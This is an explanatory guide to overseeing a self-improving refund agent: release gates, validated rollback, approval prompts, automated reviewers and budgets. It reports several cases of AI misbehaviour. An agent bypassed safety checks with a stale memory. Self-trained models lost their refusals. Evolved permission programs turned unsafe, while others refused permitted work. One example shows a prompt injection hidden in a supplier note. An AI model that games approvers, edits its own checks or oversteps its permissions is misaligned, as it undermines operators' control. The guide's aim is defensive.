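An evaluator that judged 9 of 10 examples correctly scores about 0.64, while one that judged 85 of 100 correctly scores about 0.78, so a new evaluator can't take over just by getting lucky on a few examples.

On a programming benchmark, an agent developed this way passed 82.1% of tasks it had not seen, compared with 75.0% for one developed with a fixed evaluator. The results on scientific papers are more relevant to bias. A reviewer from the comparison system accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with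 the known decisions 80% of the time.

But equal acceptance rates don't prove that the reviewer was fair. The AI-written papers had no known correct decisions, and some of the papers the reviewer learned to reject may have deserved acceptance.

The shop could test judging models on a few hundred past refund decisions that experienced staff have checked. Neither the agent nor the judging model could read or edit these cases, and a new judging model would replace the old one only if it did better on them. Staff would need to add new cases as products and policies change, or the test would favor models that apply outdated policy.

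### The limit on automated checking

Even a very good automated judge has a theoretical limit. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider a program V that decides whether to replace an agent p with a changed version q. V must always reach a decision. Ideally it would have two properties:

- It is sound, meaning that it never approves a change that isn't an improvement.
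- It is complete, meaning that it never rejects a change that is.

No program V that checks new versions of an agent can be both sound (approving only versions that perform well) and complete (approving every version that performs well) for every possible agent. The proof constructs a version q that runs V on itself. If V approves q, q performs badly, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, q performs well, so V is not complete. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that such a self-referring program exists. Keeping V secret makes q harder to find, but q still exists, and adding randomness to V doesn't remove the limit either.

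The theorem still allows useful checks. A program can easily be sound if it is allowed to reject some good changes; in the extreme case, it rejects everything. The limit also disappears if the program only has to measure performance within a fixed time on a finite number of proposals, because it can run them all. The theorem also doesn't apply to a judge that consults a person, although people make mistakes too.

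The second half of the paper is probably more important for an operator. It shows that, even without any trickery, a check with a fixed time limit can approve a series of changes that each make the agent worse. Suppose an agent can solve 20 tasks but takes longer than the limit on all of them, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After ten updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 20 to 10.

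Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would reveal the loss. The shop's daily check similarly misses complaints that arrive two weeks later. A monthly review of older tickets, including any later complaints and returns, would catch some of the mistakes that looked like successes at first.

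## Deciding which of the agent's changes to itself may run

Checks on individual refunds find mistakes only after the agent has made them. The operator can prevent some of those mistakes with the release gate, which checks each change the agent proposes to itself before the changed version runs. The gate works only if the agent can't alter it.

### What the agent may never change

The shop's agent may propose new memory notes, different wording for replies, a different order of steps, and new tools that stay inside its sandbox. If the shop trains its own model, the agent may also propose new weights. Only a person may change anything that defines, limits or evaluates the work.

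| Fixed part | What could happen if the agent could edit it |
|---|---|
| Goals and refund policy | A wrong refund would count as correct |
| Permissions | The agent could reach other customers' orders |
| Budgets | The agent could raise a cap it was about to hit |
| Evaluation sets | The cases it fails could disappear |
| Release rules | The pass mark could fall |
| Logs | The evidence of a bad change could disappear |
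| Global stop | The agent could keep running after someone stopped it |

The robot system in *RegenHarness* (2026) follows the same principle: its updater has no permission to weaken its own acceptance test.

In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) lets changes that tighten a safety rule take effect automatically once they pass the tests, but requires a person to approve changes that loosen one. Fixed software classifies each change, whatever the proposer calls it. In a demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59 without approval. Automatic tightening suits alerts better than refunds. An agent that could tighten the refund policy by itself might refuse customers who are owed money, so the shop should require approval for changes in either direction.

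The hashes that protect the sandbox's settings can also protect these files, since changing "$40" to "$400" in the refund policy produces a completely different hash. The shop records the hash when a person approves a file, and the harness stops any update or release if the file no longer matches. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (Ma and Wu, 2026) found that such checks caught all 70 local alterations in a simulated system, though they would miss an attacker who could rewrite every record and recompute every hash. The approved hashes therefore belong on a system that the agent can't write to. A matching hash shows that the policy hasn't changed since it was approved, but the policy may still be wrong.

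### The steps of a release gate

For the shop's nightly memory update, the gate could work like this:

1. The nightly job proposes new notes. The harness freezes them as a candidate version, records its hash, and notes what the change is meant to improve.
2. The harness runs the candidate in a sandbox with copies of old orders and no connection to the payment provider.
3. It gives the candidate and the running version the same test cases, including hidden ones, and compares the results.
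4. If the candidate passes, it handles a small share of live tickets.
5. If that goes well, it takes over the rest. The harness keeps the old version ready to return.

A version of the agent includes more than its notes. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies among the things a release record can cover. Without such a record, the shop might restore last week's memory with this week's tools and get an untested combination.

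Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, explains why freezing comes before testing. If the nightly job adjusts its notes after seeing a test result, those test cases have helped shape the new notes, so the new version needs to be tested on fresh cases.

### Comparing the candidate with the running version

The usual rule is to keep a change if it raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small Qwen2.5 models that repeatedly revised their own prompts, using the same 40 problems for every decision. Each run had one real improvement available. Of the changes the rule accepted, 30–42% brought no improvement on a separate set of 120 problems. Another experiment had no large improvement to find, but the rule still accepted 13–21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

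With enough attempts, some useless changes will score well by luck. ZayxShawn's remedy looks only at problems where one version is right and the other wrong. Evidence E starts at 1 and changes after each such problem:

E ← E × (1 + λ(2w − 1))

Here w is 1 if the candidate was right and 0 if the running version was, and λ sets the step size. With λ = 0.5, each win multiplies E by 1.5 and each loss halves it. The gate accepts the candidate once E reaches 20, which takes eight straight wins, or ten wins and one loss. With this threshold, a useless candidate has at most a 5% chance of acceptance. In the experiment with one real improvement, the test accepted only that improvement.

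The 5% applies to each candidate separately, so if the shop tested a useless change every night, it could accept about 18 of them in a year.

A higher average can also hide new failures. Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, compared releasing new versions of a web-browsing agent with and without a gate that limited the number of cases the old version passed and the new one failed. With the gate, there were 18 such failures and no release exceeded the preset limit. Without it, there were 95 failures and four bad releases, yet the final test score was slightly higher, at 35.0% against 34.2%.

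Small losses can also add up. Suppose the shop sorts its tests into categories, such as refunds that are due, refunds that are not due and delivery questions, and allows each category to fall by up to 2 points per update. If the gate compares each candidate only with the running version, a category could fall by 60 points over 30 nightly updates while the average kept rising. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) recommends comparing each category's score with an anchor, such as the launch version's score. In its prompt-editing experiment, a category suffered a serious loss at some point in 13 of 30 runs without an anchor, and in none of 30 with one. None of these losses showed in the final versions, so a test at the end would have missed them.

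The anchor limits the total loss in any category:

loss ≤ η + 2ε, where ε = √(ln(2Km/δ) / 2n)

Here η is the permitted fall, ε the estimation error, K the number of categories, m the number of versions tested, n the number of cases per category, and δ the accepted chance of an error larger than ε. With η = 2 points, five categories, two versions, 1,000 cases per category and δ = 5%, ε is about 5.5 points for a single night. The category could therefore lose up to 13 points, and a guarantee covering many nights would be looser.

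The shop can't collect 5,000 fresh cases a night, so it has to reuse some. Hamm and Zhang show that the gate can reuse a hidden set for many decisions if it reports only "accept" or "reject". Detailed scores would help the nightly job fit its notes to those cases. The shop should still replace the set after a fixed number of accepted changes.

These calculations assume that the scores are right. In a simulation by Lonkar, a judge overrated new versions by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gate that relied on this judge's scores accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 trials. Measuring the judge's bias on a separate sample and correcting for it kept out every harmful change, but with 5,000 cases in each sample the gate accepted only 66% of the good changes. Accepting all the good changes took 20,000 cases in each sample. The shop would do better to score refunds with the policy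 program wherever it can, and to keep the running version whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

### Releasing to a small share of work

Engineers call a limited live release a canary. Lonkar recommends deciding in advance how large it will be, what condition will stop it and who may stop it. The candidate must not adapt during the canary, because the version under observation would then no longer be the one that passed the tests.

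An agent that moves money can start in shadow mode, where it processes real tickets but the harness doesn't carry out its actions. On the shop's bad day, shadow mode would have revealed 200 proposed refunds instead of the usual 50 before the shop lost any money.

A canary on 5% of tickets would give the candidate 50 tickets a day. A good version would issue two or three refunds a day and the bad one about ten. If the harness ends the canary at the seventh refund, it will stop a good version on about 1% of days and the bad version on about 90%. Refunds during the canary would total at most $280 either way. Checking the refunds themselves before full release would help catch the bad version on the remaining 10% of days, since most of its refunds would be wrong.

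A canary doesn't suit every agent. The agent in *MOSS* (2026) serves a single user, so a new version can't be tried on a small share of users first. Instead, the user approves each switch to a new version, and a separate record identifies the last version known to work. The user's memory carries over to the new version, so going back to the old code would not remove a bad note from that memory.

Operators need the gate even if they can roll changes back. In the robot experiments in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), rollback began only after performance had fallen more than 15% below its recent median, when the faulty version was already in use. The gate could reject such a version before it was used.

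### Different tests for memory, tools and weights

| What changed | What the tests should look for | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A note that helps with one kind of ticket and misleads on another | Replay the same tickets with and without the note, including some where following it would be wrong |
| Tools | Code that works for its first task but is unsafe elsewhere | Review the code, try hostile inputs, and repeat the sandbox's access tests |
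| Weights | Changes in any behaviour, including refusals | Run the whole test set, including old tasks and harmful requests, at intervals during training |

Memory needs testing at every update, because the simulated service agent of Shao and colleagues behaved well for 60 rounds before it collapsed. People can't read a change in weights the way they can read a new note, and its effects may appear far from the training tasks. Shao and colleagues found such effects in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks it has failed. After self-training, it followed harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer recognised the danger of phishing websites it had previously avoided.

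Lonkar also suggests assigning each change a risk level before testing. New wording might need only a short canary, while a change to how the agent handles money might need a person's approval. An operator who sets the level after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one that lets the change through.

### When a tested version becomes unsafe

A version can pass every test and later become unsafe because its environment changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with small programs that check permission before acting. The tasks covered user sessions, file access, tool approval and user consent. Each run started from a correct program, called the founder, which language models repeatedly rewrote to make it more efficient or clearer without changing what it was allowed to do. A separate record of each action showed whether it was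 authorised. Programs also had to complete permitted work, so they could not succeed by refusing everything.

The founder checks permission before every action. An editor can save money by caching the answer and checking again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. The cached program passes all the original tests. Then the service adds delegated permission, where one person's access depends on someone else's. If that other person loses access, the permission ends but the token's version number stays the same, so the cached program keeps acting on the old permission, while the founder still works.

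Zhang and colleagues ran 72 histories, 24 with each of three editors, and introduced a new dependency of this kind after four rounds of editing. The new dependency made 22 of the 24 programs from GPT-5.6 Sol unsafe. Those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly failed by refusing permitted work. Those from Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did every founder. But in a separate experiment where the rules stayed the same, all 792 of GPT-5.6 Sol's selected versions were correct.

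The unsafe programs were easy to repair once the tests included the new dependency, but whether the repair ran depended on how the system chose between versions. Zhang and colleagues examined this in 48 further histories, using parts of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, two program-evolving systems that keep an archive of earlier programs with their scores. When the system relied on the old scores, it still selected an unsafe program after 100 edits in 22 of the 48 histories, although the archive in each of those 22 contained a correct alternative.

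In one history, a program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108 but would have scored zero on the current tests. The archive already held correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits. With the old scores, the third edit's program stayed in use until the end. Updating the scores immediately replaced it with the thirteenth edit's program, before the editor wrote any new code.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the selected programs on new combinations of events that were not used in editing or selection. To count as fully correct, a program had to be safe and had to complete all permitted work.

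| How the system chose, in 48 histories | Unsafe on original tests | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores, 60 edits | 22 | 25 | 6 |
| Updated scores, 60 edits | 0 | 3 | 43 |
| Old scores, 100 edits | 22 | 24 | 9 |
| Retested archive, 100 edits | 0 | 6 | 42 |

Retesting removed most of the failures but could not find errors that the tests didn't cover. One remaining faulty program stored a separate decision for each request but shared one version number across all requests. When it rechecked request A, it updated the shared number, which made an outdated decision on request B look current.

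### When every proposal fails

A gate may detect that the current version fails its checks and still leave it running. Many systems keep the current version when they reject all proposed replacements, which is reasonable only if the current version still passes.

Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with returning to the founder, starting from 42 programs that had already failed. GPT-5.6 Sol produced no acceptable replacement in 6 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 8. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, and restoring the founder made all 14 safe, partly because the founder was known to be correct. In a follow-up with full testing, all 346 unsafe selections reused code that the gate had just rejected, and nearly all came from Qwen3 Coder.

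The starting point for repairs also matters. When the three original editors worked on the current code, 14 of the 42 failed programs were still unsafe after six rounds, compared with one when the editors started again from the founder. The stronger editors repaired nearly all the programs from either starting point.

A repair that makes a program safer can also add work. One program had a user's consent to publish and received four requests, two before the user withdrew consent and two after. It carried out all four. After a repair made it compare the saved consent with the current state, it carried out the first two and refused the other two. But the repaired program asked the user four times instead of once, and the service cost rose from 16 units to 50.

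Across 288 matched histories, the programs still became much cheaper overall:

| Method | Service cost saved | Fully correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Edit for efficiency, with full tests only from round four | 60.9% | 193 of 288 |
| Full tests from the start | 43.4% | 288 of 288 |
| Validated rollback | 43.5% | 288 of 288 |

Validated rollback returns to an earlier version only if that version passes the current tests. The savings exclude the cost of testing. When each version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the amount saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including tests was 35–37% below the founder's.

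These tasks had clear rules and reliable tests, which many businesses lack. The experiment closest to customer service, which used airline and retail conversations, did not find that self-improvement made unauthorised actions more common. When a customer had withdrawn permission, the agents proposed an unauthorised action in 63 of 672 cases before six rounds of changes and in 57 of 672 afterwards. The caching failure is therefore a risk to test for, but adaptation does not inevitably cause it.

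### Going back to a version that still works

The last approved version may not be a safe fallback. For each of the 72 histories with a new dependency, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the latest program that had passed all the old tests. Under the new conditions, 20 of these programs were unsafe, 15 failed in other ways and 37 were correct.

Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. A memory saved last month may contain a note that customers have 30 days. Restoring it after some unrelated fault would bring back the old rule. The harness can avoid this with validated rollback:

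1. It stores each version's test results with the hashes of the policy and test set that produced them.
2. When the policy, the tests or a connected system changes, it retests the running version.
3. If that version fails, the harness stops it and retests the saved versions under current conditions.
4. It starts the best one that passes. If none does, the agent pauses and staff handle the tickets until a new version passes.

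Zhang and colleagues tested the last case by adding a requirement that no saved program met, including the founder. The editor produced a working program after one round in 23 of 24 histories, and after two rounds in the other. Pausing therefore added a one-round delay in only one history, and the usual rule would have run an unsafe program during that round. A real repair could take much longer, so the shop needs enough staff on call to take over. Changing versions also doesn't recover refunds the agent has already paid, so the shop has to recover those separately.

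### Checking the release rules themselves

The gate is software and may contain mistakes. A model checker can look for them by testing whether statements such as "no version runs unless it has passed the gate" hold in every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. Statements that must hold in all of those states are called invariants.

Soni applied this method to an agent system in which every action needs a single-use token from the control software. The simplified model had 291 reachable states, none of which allowed the agent to act without a valid token, use a token twice or act after a supervisor had stopped it. Soni also built three models that each broke one of these rules, to make sure that the checker could detect violations. It found the missing-token fault in four steps, the reused token in five and the action after a stop in eight.

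A second model covered all 72 possible inputs to the release gate. It checked that the gate accepts only verified improvements, that the agent can't edit the acceptance rules, that every change can be reversed in one step, that the tests are current, and that the agent's confidence doesn't count as evidence. The checker caught all five broken versions. In a run with a real model, accuracy rose from 20% to 70% under the gate, which rejected one candidate that only sounded more confident and another that was less accurate.

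The proof covers only the states in the model. A larger system may have states that the small model lacks, and the real code may differ from the model. To reduce the second risk, Soni replays records of the system's actions through the model and fails the release if the model rejects one. The learned parts of the system remain outside the proof, and all of the tests ran on Soni's own software.

The model also takes the test result as given. Even if the shop proved that no memory update runs without passing the gate, the note about prompt refunds could still go live if none of the gate's test cases included a customer asking for a refund they were not due.

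## Asking a person before irreversible actions

With an approval gate, the harness holds a risky action until a person allows it. This gives the operator another chance to prevent damage if a bad version passes the release gate. The approval gate is most useful for actions the operator can't undo. Its main weakness is that people who get many requests approve nearly all of them.

### How the gate works

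The gate belongs in the harness, so the agent can't choose whether to use it. In the shop, it could handle a refund like this:

1. The agent requests a refund, and the harness holds the request instead of sending it to the payment provider.
2. The harness shows an approver the exact order, amount and recipient, and what the refund will do. It takes these from the request and the shop's records, never from the agent's own description.
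3. If the approver agrees, the harness records an approval for that order, amount and recipient. The approval works once and expires after an hour.
4. Just before sending the refund, the harness checks that the request still matches the approval and that nobody has refunded the order in the meantime.

Without the match in step 4, the agent could get approval for $40 and send $400. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends a fresh check whenever the arguments change after the review. Approvals expire because an action approved on Monday may no longer be right by Friday. Microsoft applies similar limits to the credentials of its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and fixes faults in cloud systems. Each credential works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation.

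The approval requirement also has to cover every way an agent can produce the same effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including by deleting, corrupting or leaking them. In 77 of them, the harness had rules for its built-in file tools that didn't apply to shell commands, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with those tools could still delete it with a shell command.

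Approvers need to be able to say how far a refusal extends. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they recommend distinguishing the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. If a shop employee refuses a $40 refund, the agent might reasonably try $20 next, but the employee might have meant that the customer is owed nothing.

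### Showing the consequence

An approver can't judge a request without knowing what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. The command follows instructions in a separate file, so a request with exactly the same text deletes only temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

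Caper is a system that runs a command in a sandbox with no network access, records the effects and has a model approve or reject them. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the earlier state. On 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks with a harmless tool.

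Caper can't rehearse a refund this way, because restoring the sandbox doesn't bring back money that has left the shop. The shop's harness has to work out the consequence from the order and payment records before it sends anything.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display affects people's decisions about an agent's requests. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

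| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

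Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two displays arranged the same facts differently, and the adjusted difference in unsafe approvals between them was 7.9 percentage points (95% credible interval: 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). The arrangement may therefore have made no difference to safety, though it did seem to save a few seconds per decision.

The better displays may also have made people slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests. Real approvers will probably do worse than these volunteers at spotting bad requests, because they rarely see one, while half the requests in the experiment were bad.

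### Harm from steps that are each permitted

Sometimes no single request looks wrong. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient approved and the file name unremarkable, but the report contains the invoice rows the user wanted to keep private.

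Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that detects such cases by recording where each file's contents came from. The record for a new file includes the history of everything the agent read to make it. Before each important action, the monitor compares this record with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

The monitor was tested with two small models, each in 120 runs that contained an attack. When the harness blocked both violations and unknowns, the number of runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. In a separate test, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when it kept no record of those steps.

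The monitor depends on complete records. When some records were missing, blocking every unknown case cut completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a person, along with a list of the missing evidence.

The shop's bad day is a simpler case of the same problem, because only the number of refunds is alarming. A prompt could show that this is the 73rd refund of the day and that the shop normally issues 50.

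### How much attention people pay

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests may well be safe.

In an experiment reported in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

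The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated alternative. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% is good evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts. The initial 17% is just as important, because it means most testers missed the danger even before they had seen many prompts.

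Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. Some reports fall into both groups.

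Among the reports where the outcome was known, 40% involved files or secrets that nobody could fully recover. These are public complaints and security reports, so they show how approval fails but not how often.

### Asking about plans, rules or single actions

In theory, asking about every action gives a person the most control. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent products and noted that one ordinary programming task can trigger dozens of them. An operator can reduce the number of prompts in several ways.

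In **plan approval**, a person reviews the agent's proposed steps once. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They seem to examine plans more closely, although some plan rejections are probably about style or approach. Microsoft warns that if a person approves only the plan, everything after it runs unchecked. The harness can reduce this risk by allowing only the calls listed in the plan and asking the person again about any others.

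**A person can review the result before it takes effect.** Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as usual (99%) with fewer interruptions. The shop could similarly hold the day's refunds in a queue until the evening. Customers would wait a few hours longer, but the shop could cancel any queued refund without asking for the money back.

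With **standing rules**, a person decides in advance which actions the agent may take, which it must ask about and which it may never take. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that the harness apply the "never" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and ask a person about any action that neither covers. Wang and colleagues warn that rules tend to become more permissive over time, because each click on "always allow" adds a permission and nothing removes it.

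**Use an automated reviewer.** A second model judges each action and blocks the risky ones or sends them to a person.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three of these designs. 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. The first group was asked to approve every action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest, including all seven excessive ones. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

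| Design | Participants | Average number of prompts | Excessive actions blocked | Excessive actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than having a person approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference was still statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan later added participants to the rules group alone, but the result was similar in the original randomised sample.

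The rules blocked so little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked every excessive action and no useful one, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". The experiment doesn't show why this group approved more requests than the others.

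The shop should decide as much as possible in advance, because "ask" only postpones a decision, often to a moment when the approver is busy. Yan suggests that the system could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a person should examine the past cases before confirming such a rule. A self-adapting agent should never turn approvals into rules by itself. Its nightly update also should not count an approval as success, because the agent may then learn to write requests that tired people accept.

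### What an automated reviewer catches

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using a model to review actions that fixed rules haven't already allowed. A fast first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

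The reviewer caught about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent went further than the user would have approved. This estimate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

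In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. Willison agrees that automated review is better than constant prompts but points out that the other 11% would have gone ahead. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, criticises commercial agents for offering automated review as the only alternative to constant prompts, sometimes without letting users control it.

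An automated reviewer also needs current evidence. Microsoft told its agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check, but the agent relied on a stored record of an earlier case in which shutting down had been safe and went ahead anyway. Microsoft now requires a person's approval for every change and blocks deletions. It is also building an automated reviewer that considers the operation, its target and the evidence, and sends the action to a person if evidence is missing. This rule is particularly important for a self-adapting agent, because its memory will keep providing earlier cases that it could use in place of current evidence.

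### Who approves, and what happens if nobody answers

The approver needs the authority to allow the action and enough knowledge to judge it. Microsoft assigns this authority by role. People who may chat with its agent can't change its shared settings, and people who manage those settings can't approve the most powerful actions. The agent can never have more authority than the person it is working for. In the shop, a customer can therefore request a refund but can't approve it, however the request is worded.

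Some actions justify two approvers, especially if one mistake would do serious harm or an approver could profit from the decision. If their mistakes are independent, two approvers who each miss 24.2% of bad requests, as with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, will both miss only 5.9%. But if each misses 86.4%, as Anthropic's testers did, both will still miss 75%, so a second approver adds little if neither is paying attention. Each should see the original records separately, without knowing what the other decided.

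An agent should treat silence as refusal when an action can't be undone. Yan proposes letting an action go ahead after a countdown unless the user cancels it, but only if the action is reversible. Claude Code's auto mode asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if it is running where nobody can answer.

The shop's settings might look like this:

| Request | Who approves | If nobody answers |
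|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $40 that the policy program confirms is due | Nobody, up to a daily cap | No answer is needed |
| Refund up to $40 that needs judgement, such as a photo of a damaged product | Support staff | The request expires and staff take over the ticket |
| Refund of more than $40 | A support manager | The request expires and staff take over the ticket |
| Refund of more than $1,000 | A support manager and someone in finance, separately | The request expires and staff take over the ticket |
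| Use of a new tool | An engineer | The tool stays unavailable |

When a request expires, the agent should tell the customer that a person is looking into it. The harness should stop the agent from resubmitting the request, because repeated requests would wear down the approvers.

### What approval would have done on the bad day

Suppose the shop had asked a person about every refund on its bad day, when the agent proposed 200 and only 50 were due. The next table applies the rates from Hossain and colleagues' experiment to that case. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because the volunteers judged 12 requests each, about different kinds of work.

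| | Plain prompt | Consequence display |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer 200 prompts | 54 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| Refunds approved that were not due | 82 of 150 | 36 of 150 |
| Money lost | $3,280 | $1,440 |
| Refunds refused that were due | 4 of 50 | 7 of 50 |

The better display would have saved $1,840 and taken about an hour of extra work. But a person who answers 200 prompts in a row will probably get tired. If the approver caught only 13.6% of the wrong refunds, the rate for Anthropic's testers, about 130 would get through and the shop would lose $5,200.

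A common way to save time is to ask for approval only when the amount is large. If the shop had required approval only for refunds above $200, the bad day would have produced no approval requests, because every refund was $40, and the shop would have lost the full $6,000. An agent could also avoid the check on a $400 payout by splitting it into ten refunds of $40.

The policy program would have helped more than either display, because it could refuse most of the 150 automatically and leave people only the cases that need judgement.

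### Fewer prompts or always asking

One reason to ask a person every time is that only people know what they want. Wang and colleagues argue that an automated reviewer has to infer people's wishes from instructions that are often vague, and that an attacker may be able to mislead the reviewer as well as the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

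Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful. Automated review cut prompts from 18 to 10, but participants approved at least as many of the excessive actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, in which case cutting them would help little.

The case for asking less often is that few people can stay careful through many prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and warns that a malicious request can pass unnoticed after hundreds of routine ones. Anthropic's testers and the users who turned prompts off provide evidence for this. An operator who insists on asking every time may end up with no approval at all.

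The second case is stronger for an agent that handles as many tickets as the shop's. The shop can cut approval prompts with its policy program and a daily refund cap, much as the sandbox cut Claude Code's by 84%. The agent should still ask a person before any rare and costly action, such as a $2,000 refund, because someone who gets two such requests a day has time to check the order.

Even a few approval prompts can become a formality. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automation weakens the skills overseers need. The shop's approvers could keep in practice by handling some refund tickets themselves.

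The shop should also test whether its approvers notice mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring approval times and rejection rates, and planting incorrect proposals that the harness blocks even if the approver accepts them. Rejection rates alone are hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean a careless approver or a good agent. If the shop plants 20 wrong refunds a month and an approver allows 15 of them, this approval step offers little protection, and the shop can improve the display or send that person fewer requests.

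## Setting budgets and a global stop

An approval gate checks one action at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up from many ordinary actions. A budget limits the total, and once the agent has used it up, the harness blocks further actions of that kind, however reasonable each one looks. A global stop halts the whole system with one command.

### What to cap

An agent can do damage without spending money, so a spending cap alone is not enough. The shop might start with these settings and adjust them after a few weeks.

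| What to cap | What the cap contains | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Many small wrong payments | $3,000 in refunds a day |
| Running time | An agent stuck in a loop | 10 minutes per ticket |
| Computing | A runaway bill for model use | Twice the usual daily bill |
| Tool calls | Endless searching | 30 per ticket |
| Retries | Duplicate actions | 5 when reading a record, 0 when sending a refund |
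| Sub-agents | Copies that start more copies | 2 per ticket, which can't start others |
| Self-updates | Fast drift away from the tested version | 1 memory update a night |
| Irreversible actions | A flood of messages or deletions | 3 replies per ticket |

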